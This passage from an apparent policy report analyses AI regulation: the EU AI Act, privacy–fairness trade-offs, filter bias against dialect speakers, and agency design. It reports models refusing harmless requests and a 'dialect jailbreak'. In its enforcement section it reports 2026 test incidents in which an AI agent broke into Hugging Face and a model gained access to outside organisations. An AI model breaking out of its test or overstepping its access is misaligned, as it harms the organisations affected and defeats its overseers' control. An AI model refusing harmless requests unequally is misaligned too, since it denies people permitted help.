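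European law permits companies to use such data to look for bias. The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring programs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended it to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The lawmakers reasoned that an organisation can introduce bias by how it uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk class can discriminate too.

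The permission is narrow. Under the new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, an organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be adequate. It must record why it needs the data, limit re-use, control and document access, and not share the data with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the use remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards, and the final text largely meets their requests.

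Some of these safeguards could make outside checks harder. A company might argue that an independent auditor is one of the "other parties" and refuse access to individual records. After the company deletes the data, nobody can repeat its test. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep counts of applicants and wrong rejections for each group. These counts don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

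### When privacy protection costs small groups more

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to protect individuals in a dataset. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record has only a limited effect on what an algorithm produces. For any two datasets x and y that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, the algorithm M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

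where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Ignoring δ, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7 if ε is 1, but by a factor of 148 if ε is 5.

Algorithms achieve this by adding random noise, which distorts results more for small groups. Suppose the noise typically changes each group's count of wrong rejections by 10. The measured rate of wrong rejections then shifts by about 0.1 percentage points for the 9,000 majority applicants, 1 point for the 1,000 minority applicants, and 20 points for a group of 50. An auditor could no longer tell whether the program treated the smallest group badly. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that strong privacy noise similarly put the minority at a disadvantage in artificial datasets modelled group by group.

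The usual method for training a neural network privately calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a set size, and then adds noise. Examples from under-represented groups tend to call for larger changes, so the shrinking removes more of what the model could have learned from them. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) traces the discovery of this effect to a 2019 study. In the paper's experiments with ε at 5, overall accuracy fell on all six datasets and the accuracy gap between groups widened on four, one of which compared handwritten digits rather than people. Choosing training settings for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated the extra unfairness on only one. Results also differed between measures of fairness, so a company could pick a measure that made its model look unaffected.

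People in small groups may also have the most to gain from privacy protection. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell from a model's predictions that it had been trained on a particular patient's records. If the training data came only from cancer patients, a successful attack would reveal that the patient had cancer. On average the attack did little better than guessing, but for some patients it worked almost perfectly. In data from an emergency department, the share of patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most vulnerable 1 per cent of records as in the whole dataset. The share of Black patients was 31 per cent higher. Differential privacy reduced the risk for everyone.

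The same patients could therefore gain the most privacy and lose the most accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence that removes the examples a model is likely to memorise. In an experiment with coloured digits, the defence removed examples from minority groups more often, and the model then performed worse on those groups.

The overall loss of accuracy also varies widely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists a study of chest scans in which accuracy fell from 99.5 to 97.4 per cent at ε = 8, and a study of skin images in which it fell from 69 to about 43 per cent at ε = 3.

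Privacy protection can sometimes reduce bias. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared a small language model trained with differential privacy with two similar models trained without it. In a test using pairs of nearly identical sentences, the private model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63 and 64 per cent for the others (50 per cent is neutral). The private model was not consistently less biased when writing text, classifying people or answering questions. But all three models did little better than chance on many of the classification tasks and questions, so those results are weak evidence about bias in either direction. Because only one private model was available to test, the safest policy is to require accuracy figures for each group with and without the privacy protection.

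### What disclosure gives to attackers

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness makes AI safer because independent researchers can examine models and develop their own safeguards. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, and Columbia University funded the meeting that led to the report. The report gives content filters as an example. Researchers often measure a filter's accuracy using the probability it assigns to each answer, but some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. An auditor can then see only whether the filter blocked something, not how close the decision was.

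Attackers can use the same probabilities. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on, and Knolle and colleagues' attack exploits this difference. They tried it on two openly available models for reading chest X-rays, using one other ready-made model for comparison and no specialised hardware. The attack scored 0.61 and 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These averages are modest, but they are a poor guide to the risk to individual patients. Knolle and colleagues recommend verifiable protections such as differential privacy, strict access controls, or both.

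A regulator can resolve much of this conflict by giving auditors more access than the public. An accredited auditor could see the probabilities under a duty of confidentiality, while the public would see error rates for each group. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so the regulator should occasionally have another auditor repeat the work.

Security flaws raise the question of whether to publish at all. François and colleagues quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which said security specialists generally agree that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway. This argument is most convincing for flaws that a company can repair soon after learning about them. It is much less convincing for instructions on making a pathogen, because no equivalent repair exists. It is also weak for publishing a model's weights,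 the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Monitoring users and checking who they are

The regulation of July 2026 also banned certain AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, a safety rule in the broad sense, covers systems intended to produce such material and those that foreseeably do so without reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Companies that run a system through a website may also need to follow up on misuse and report it, in full compliance with privacy law. The law therefore addresses both safety and privacy, but it doesn't specify how much user material companies may inspect.

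Monitoring for very rare crimes mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 want help with a biological weapon, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those 100 but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, including biology students and novelists. Employees who read all the flagged conversations would read more than 1,000 innocent people's conversations for each dangerous person they found. That loss of privacy might be justified to prevent a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for detecting ordinary rudeness.

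A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request without anyone recording who made it, so refusals intrude on privacy less than monitoring does. But someone can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them over several weeks, and a company can detect this only if it keeps past conversations. A regulator could allow companies to store conversations longer to detect a short list of catastrophic misuses, require a second automated check before an employee reads anything, and forbid using the stored conversations for advertising.

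If 95 per cent of a chatbot's users are adults, age checks meant to protect children collect information about 19 adults for every child. A company that stored passports with conversations would attract thieves, and some adults would stop asking about illness or sexuality. A separate service could check the passport and tell the chatbot company only that the user is over 18. Estimating age from a photograph avoids the need for a passport, but a regulator would then have to check whether the estimates were equally accurate for all groups.

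Sometimes a rule that protects privacy requires proof of identity. For systems intended to make intimate images, the lawmakers want safeguards that let the company obtain and prove the consent of the person shown. The company would then have to keep evidence connecting a real person to a sexual image. It protects that person against false claims of consent, but could humiliate them if it leaked.

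### Whom safety filters block

Filters that block sexual, violent or hateful material can make more mistakes with some groups' language than with others'. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) rewrote 4,616 image requests in five varieties of English and ran them through several filters. The table shows how often NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged harmless requests and how often OpenAI's moderation tool caught harmful ones.

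| Variety of English | Harmless requests NSFW-T flagged | Harmful requests OpenAI's tool caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked speakers of Chicano English almost three times as often as speakers of standard English. OpenAI's tool rarely flagged harmless requests in any variety, but it missed more harmful ones in most dialects than in standard English, and anyone trying to evade it could exploit that gap. Random spelling mistakes had little effect on NSFW-T's false alarms, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain them. However, a language model wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers might have written them differently.

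A company that published only an average would barely notice the problem. If 5 per cent of harmless requests were in Chicano English and the rest in standard English, NSFW-T's overall false-alarm rate would be 17 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent for standard English alone.

The remedy may be a small change to the training data. When Kim and colleagues retrained the filter on standard English only, its accuracy was 95 per cent on average but 68 per cent for the worst-served group. Balanced training data removed the gap, and a training set with only 1 per cent dialect examples nearly removed it. They tested one filter, with training and test requests from the same collection, so real users' language may be harder for it to classify. But the result suggests that a regulator can sometimes demand a fairer filter without accepting a less safe one.

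Other choices do involve a trade-off. Kim and colleagues also compared two safeguards that act while a program generates an image. PromptGuard spoiled many more harmless images when the request was in dialect, while Safe Latent Diffusion hardly affected harmless images in any variety. But according to one of the image classifiers they used, 78 to 88 per cent of the harmful images requested in dialect stayed harmful under Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 1 to 9 per cent under PromptGuard. A regulator that considered only equal treatment would therefore choose Safe Latent Diffusion, even though it blocked far fewer harmful images.

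Chatbots can also respond differently when users state who they are. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that one model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a request when the user claimed to be a black man than when he claimed to be white. A second model never refused. Refusals fell sharply when the user wrote in African American English without stating his race, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". But refusals were about as rare in standard English when the user gave no identity, so leaving out the statement probably explains most of the fall. About 98 per cent of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Some may have been misunderstandings rather than safety measures, but users still had to ask again.

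Filters often seem to react to words instead of meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, and refused 17.8 per cent of the English prompts about a "Black person". *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial tools and found that they relied heavily on the names of groups. They flagged people answering hate speech but missed coded abuse that named nobody. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of unequal protection, in which a model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but produced them about the French.

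Slurs that communities have reclaimed are an especially hard case. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI models and moderation systems, plus an older tool, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. No system reliably agreed with the judgements of people from the communities concerned, and performance was worst on the slur that black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Several of the models were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

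Greater transparency made some of these mistakes easier to correct. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed language to the instructions of six systems. Four then came closer to the communities' judgements, though one of them improved largely because it became less likely to flag anything, including real abuse. The other two got worse. Two further systems had built-in criteria, so a platform could not correct them this way.

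These studies cover offensive and sexual material, so they do not show whether filters against weapons or cyberattacks have the same faults. Regulators should test those filters on different groups too. Wrongly blocking a vaccine researcher does more harm than wrongly blocking someone who wanted an amusing picture, but missing a real request for help with a weapon could do far more harm than either.

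### Measures that serve several goals

Incident reporting, like the disclosure of test results, can help with several risks at once. A single form can cover what happened, how many people were harmed, which groups they belonged to, whether personal data leaked and whether the system got around its controls. A privacy authority and a safety institute could then use the same report. The form should leave out victims' names unless an investigator needs them, and companies should be able to report unrepaired security flaws confidentially.

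An outside audit can also cover several risks in one visit. The auditors already need access to the system and people who understand it, so adding a test of the filter in five dialects costs less than commissioning a separate study. They should report results for the worst-affected group as well as the average. This would have revealed the 30 per cent rejection rate in the hiring example, the dialect speakers whom NSFW-T blocked and the patients whom an attacker could identify. Auditors can still miss harms that nobody asked them to look for, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one.

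Whistleblower protection can help regulators learn some of what audits miss. An employee may know that her company buried a test showing discrimination, copied customers' data without permission or released a model despite alarming results. A law that protects only warnings about catastrophes would not protect her in the first two cases. Besides protection from dismissal, she needs a secure way to reach a regulator who can understand technical evidence and will investigate her report. Publishing the evidence herself might expose customers' records or help attackers.

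These measures still take inspectors' time, so they reduce competition between goals without ending it. Their usefulness also depends on what regulators do with the results. If a regulator collects thousands of incident reports and reads none, it increases companies' costs and the amount of sensitive data in storage without making anyone safer.

### Recording side effects before adopting a rule

A regulator can write a short record of side effects for each proposed rule:

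1. State which harm the rule should reduce and by how much.
2. Ask specialists in each of the other goals, and people whom the rule would affect, to describe how it could cause harm.
3. Try the rule on a small scale and measure those effects separately for each group.
4. Compare at least one other design, and subtract the expected side effects from the harm each design would prevent.
5. Publish the reasons for the choice, the side effects the regulator is prepared to accept and the date when it will check them.

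The table shows part of a record for an invented rule that requires image generators to filter sexual requests.

| Goal | Possible side effect | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Companies store requests to find repeat offenders | How many people's requests employees read, and how long companies keep them |
| Fairness | Filters block harmless requests in some dialects | False alarms in each dialect |
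| Transparency | Companies conceal their criteria to prevent evasion | Whether blocked users learn why and can appeal |
| Safety | Users switch to downloadable models without filters | How many switch and what they produce |

Subtracting a rule's side effects from its benefits keeps small side effects from blocking a good rule. Suppose the hiring audits that prevent $500 million of harm require a database with a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm from a leak is $20 million, so the audits still prevent a net $480 million. If a side effect can't sensibly be priced, the regulator can limit it instead, for example by setting a maximum rate of false alarms for any group. It should avoid limiting only the difference between groups, because a company could comply by blocking more harmless requests from everyone.

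European law already contains parts of this procedure. Organisations that use sensitive data to look for bias must record why they needed it. Some deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the 2026 regulation lets them refer to or reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. Deployers should still read the two assessments together, since a safeguard described in one may create a risk covered by the other.

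The lawmakers also acknowledged that their ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argued that its narrow scope makes this proportionate. Their explanation lists privacy among the rights the ban protects but not among those it restricts, even though detecting abuse can mean inspecting what users type. A record with a separate line for each goal would have made this omission easier to notice.

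## Writing priorities into law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act ranks risks by sorting AI systems according to their use and attaching heavier duties to the uses lawmakers considered more dangerous. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but lawmakers did not calculate scores from the two. The Act's purpose, as the European Parliament and Council restated it in 2026, is to promote trustworthy AI and support innovation while ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights".

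A system can therefore count as dangerous because it may injure people or because it may discriminate against them, and nobody has to weigh one harm against the other. "Safety" in this phrase mostly means protection from physical harm, such as injury from a faulty medical device, rather than the prevention of catastrophes.

### Four tiers of AI system

The Act's four tiers are usually called unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). The Act bans uses in the unacceptable tier, including exploiting people's age or disability to manipulate them harmfully, scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. Most of the bans protect privacy, equality or freedom from manipulation. Lawmakers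 made trade-offs even here, letting police use live face recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act in two cases. The first is when it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent inspection before sale. The second is when it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. A system with a listed use is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow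 clerical task, unless it profiles people.

The third tier imposes only transparency duties. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it covers AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The tiers can overlap, so a high-risk system that interacts with people must also disclose that it is a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the minimal tier and have almost no duties under the Act.

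Companies may struggle to tell which tier their AI systems are in. In a study cited by Al-Maamari, the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 18 per cent of more than 100 AI systems as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The institute used a draft of the Act, so the undecided share may be lower under the final text. If it isn't, the regulator will spend much of its time deciding whom the rules cover before it can check compliance.

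The Act addresses bias mainly through its high-risk tier, which covers hiring, lending and policing. The bans give privacy some protection, but most of it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which applies alongside the Act. Transparency requirements appear throughout the Act. Users must be told that they are talking to a machine, employers must receive instructions for the hiring programs they buy, and people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used it for an explanation.

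### Adding a use to the high-risk list

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but Article 7 of the Act sets two conditions. The new use must fall within one of the eight areas, and it must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria when comparing these risks.

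Four of the factors the Commission considers describe the system: its purpose, how widely it is used, what data it processes, and how far it acts on its own and whether a person can overrule it. Two concern the harm it has already done or raised serious concerns about, and the harm it could do, including how intense that harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group. Three concern whether the people affected can avoid the system, whether they are in a weaker position than whoever uses it, and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. The last two are the system's benefits and how well existing law already prevents or remedies the harm.

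To add programs that screen tenants for private landlords to the Act's high-risk list, the Commission would first have to argue that renting a home is an essential private service. The rest of the case would be fairly easy, because applicants can seldom refuse the check and have less power than landlords. A companion chatbot that made lonely people dependent on it might look just as bad under the eleven criteria, but it belongs to none of the eight areas, so the Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act to include it.

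Like the Council of Europe's variables, the criteria have no fixed weights. Article 7 also doesn't specify which listed use the Commission should compare a new one with, and a new use is much easier to add if the comparison is with the least dangerous one on the list. Under the Act, however, no outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easy to reverse. The wrongful rejection of a job applicant therefore doesn't count as easy to reverse, even if the employer could reopen her application.

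The Commission can rely on reports and documented allegations of past harm, which favours well-recorded harms. It can also act on serious concerns before any harm has occurred.

### Separate duties for the most capable models

The four tiers do little about catastrophic risk because they classify most systems by intended purpose, and a chatbot could help someone culture viruses even though it isn't sold for that purpose. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers therefore added a second set of rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

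The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

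The amount of computation is easy to measure before anyone is harmed, but it is a better sign of dangerous capabilities than of bias. A small model can discriminate against as many people as a large one if it is used in a popular hiring program.

The maximum fines are the closest the Act comes to a numerical ranking. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, including a developer's failure to deal with systemic risk, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. The maximum fine is therefore higher for reading employees' emotions than for neglecting the risk of losing control of a model. This probably reflects how clear the rules are as much as how bad the harms would be, since a company can easily tell whether it sells emotion recognition to employers but not whether its safety testing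 was good enough.

### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't explain in detail how. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to the experts' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the whole process had nearly 1,000 participants.

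The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation. Its first guiding principle was alignment with EU law and values, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The drafters had moved discrimination and privacy out of the list of risks that every developer of such models had to assess and into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration".

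They explained that these harms were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and named the Act's rules for AI systems, the GDPR and two laws on large online companies. A good argument for this is that whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it, so the hiring program may be the best place to test for discrimination. The third draft also limited developers' selection of further risks to those specific to the models' most advanced capabilities, which follows the wording of the Act's definition.

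The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected to both the reasoning and the result. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that its preamble mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. CDT thought the drafters should have considered how many people a model reaches as well as its new capabilities. For example, a leading model might write slightly worse references for women, as much smaller models might too. The drafters would not count this as a systemic risk because it does not come from the model's advanced capabilities, but on CDT's reading it could be one, since thousands of products might inherit the fault.

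CDT also argued that advanced capabilities can make bias worse. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who used it. This finding contradicts the idea that discrimination is only an old problem, though it doesn't show that every kind of bias grows with model size.

The strongest part of CDT's case concerns the other laws, which leave gaps:

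- The Act's high-risk rules cover systems, so a biased model in a product outside the high-risk tier may escape them. A company that builds a hiring program on someone else's model may also be unable to correct the model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.
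- The GDPR does apply to some models, but regulators have to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

Because these risks were optional, developers did not have to define an unacceptable level of discrimination, though they had to define one for each mandatory risk. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified, so they had no duty to look for any it had left out. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the Code would be a poor model for later technical standards and that it departed from the international scientific consensus. The argument about consensus weakened when the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped privacy and bias.

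The final Code, of July 2025, partly answered the critics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that developers must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this as compiling a list from broad categories that include public health, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, whereas it must always assess the risk from biological weapons.

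The Code does not limit what the law covers. As the European Parliament and Council noted in 2026, such codes have limited legal effect, and signatories are not presumed to comply with the law. Officials could still ask a signatory what it had done about discrimination, but the Code makes this less likely because a company that has followed it will have much less to show about discrimination than about weapons.

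### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The drafters had left discrimination largely to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed those rules through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The table shows the main dates before and after the change.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
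|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for intimate images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
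| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise companies and inspect products. The European Parliament and Council wrote that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The official reason is believable, because by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

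But the delay was also a choice, because the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards bodies fail to deliver. The EU had produced detailed guidance for general-purpose models in nine months. If it had considered biased hiring as urgent as loss of control, it could have put the same effort into both.

Some changes go beyond timing. The amendments loosened a duty already in force, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to them, states that nothing in force was rolled back. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't make a product high-risk unless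 its failure would endanger people. They moved machinery to a separate law that is to contain equivalent requirements by August 2028. But they also added the two bans and let more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias.

The delay has changed which risks officials can act on first, though the law still treats the same uses as dangerous. Under the original schedule, a regulator could have demanded both a bias assessment of a hiring program and a weapons assessment of a frontier model from August 2026. For another 16 months after that date, it can demand only the weapons assessment under the Act. The delay does not simply put safety ahead of rights, because it also covers critical infrastructure and medical devices, where the main danger is physical, and nearly all the rules that stayed on schedule for ordinary AI systems protect rights or transparency.

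The postponement weakens privacy protection the least, because data protection authorities can still enforce the GDPR. Equality law still prohibits discrimination in hiring, but rejected applicants seldom have the evidence that the postponed duties to test and document systems would have produced. The postponement may also affect the right to an explanation. Lawmakers did not postpone that right, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply yet.

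The delay could also have effects after the new deadline. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. An employer could buy a hiring program first sold in November 2027 and use it for years without it ever having to meet the rules, while a competitor's identical program, first sold in January 2028, would have to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Software changes often, so many older programs will lose their exemption, but companies now have a reason to avoid redesigns that might make their programs fairer.

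### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Hill notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists five examples of large-scale risk: the four in the Code and threats to fundamental rights. The Office shares responsibility for the bans and transparency rules with the Act's other regulators. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

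The AI Office's staff is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Digital Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" but sets no number.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, that summer's test incidents were an obvious place for the Office to start its inquiries. The OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Brando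 Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company's blog post.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman told companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October (European Commission). Five days later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's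 requests covered issues such as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not mention discrimination, though monitoring could reveal some of it.

No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The first prominent cases under the Act concern loss of control, partly because of which rules were ready, but also because the incidents were serious and public, and ignoring them would have been hard to defend. Supporters of stronger rights enforcement have a voice in the Act's Advisory Forum, which can advise the Commission but can't open a case. In November the forum elected a deputy director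 of CDT's European branch as one of its two chairs, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The investigations may also show how much the Act can do about catastrophic risk. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover testing, because it exempts research and development on models before they go on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test in which a model breaks into real companies counts as real-world testing. But the Act's definition describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an escape from one. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could regulate a dangerous model once a company sold it in Europe, but would have little power before release, when the company may not yet know what the model can do.

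## Dividing the risks between agencies in Britain, the United States and China

The European Union sets most of its AI priorities in one statute. Britain, the United States and China rely more on dividing the risks between agencies, so a risk's priority depends on which agency is responsible for it, how much money that agency has and what it can force companies to do. A government can lower a risk's priority without saying so by assigning the risk to an agency with few investigators.

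### One agency or several

Suppose a government employs 50 inspectors at a privacy regulator and 50 at an AI safety institute. One more inspector would prevent $2 million of harm a year at the regulator and $10 million at the institute. If those figures held for each person moved, transferring ten inspectors to the institute would prevent an additional $80 million of harm a year. The director of a single agency covering both risks could order the move within a week. Two agencies have separate budgets and statutes, and neither director has much reason to give up staff, so ministers or parliament would have to intervene. A single agency would also have all the evidence about a general-purpose model, which may leak data, discriminate and help with cyberattacks.

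That flexibility is dangerous when the estimates are poor. If the director of the only AI agency wrongly decides that bias hardly matters, nobody will work on it. A separate equality regulator has its own statute and must act on discrimination however the safety institute ranks it. Existing regulators also know their industries, while a new AI agency would have to hire its own experts, such as doctors and crash investigators. Al-Maamari cites two American examples, the Food and Drug Administration, which classifies AI medical devices by the danger to patients, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which deals with self-driving cars.

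When agencies divide the work, some risks are left without an agency to cover them. Al-Maamari concludes that Britain's sector-by-sector approach can respond quickly but may cover some areas badly, and that American enforcement may be fragmented. China's central directives take effect quickly but leave little room for outside scrutiny. His comparison draws on policy documents, interviews and case studies, so it can't show which arrangement prevented the most harm.

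A government could also keep its separate enforcers and add one small body that studies every AI risk, publishes a comparison of them and lends its testers to the enforcers. The body couldn't shift money between agencies, but parliament would at least know where the money might do more good. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, was fairly close to this design.

### Britain's change from safety to security

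The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak gave the AI Safety Institute a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would work on the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

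Kyle gave several reasons. The AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and the public expected an organisation like this one to work on security. His department was also already dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks that systems are safe and responsible to adopt.

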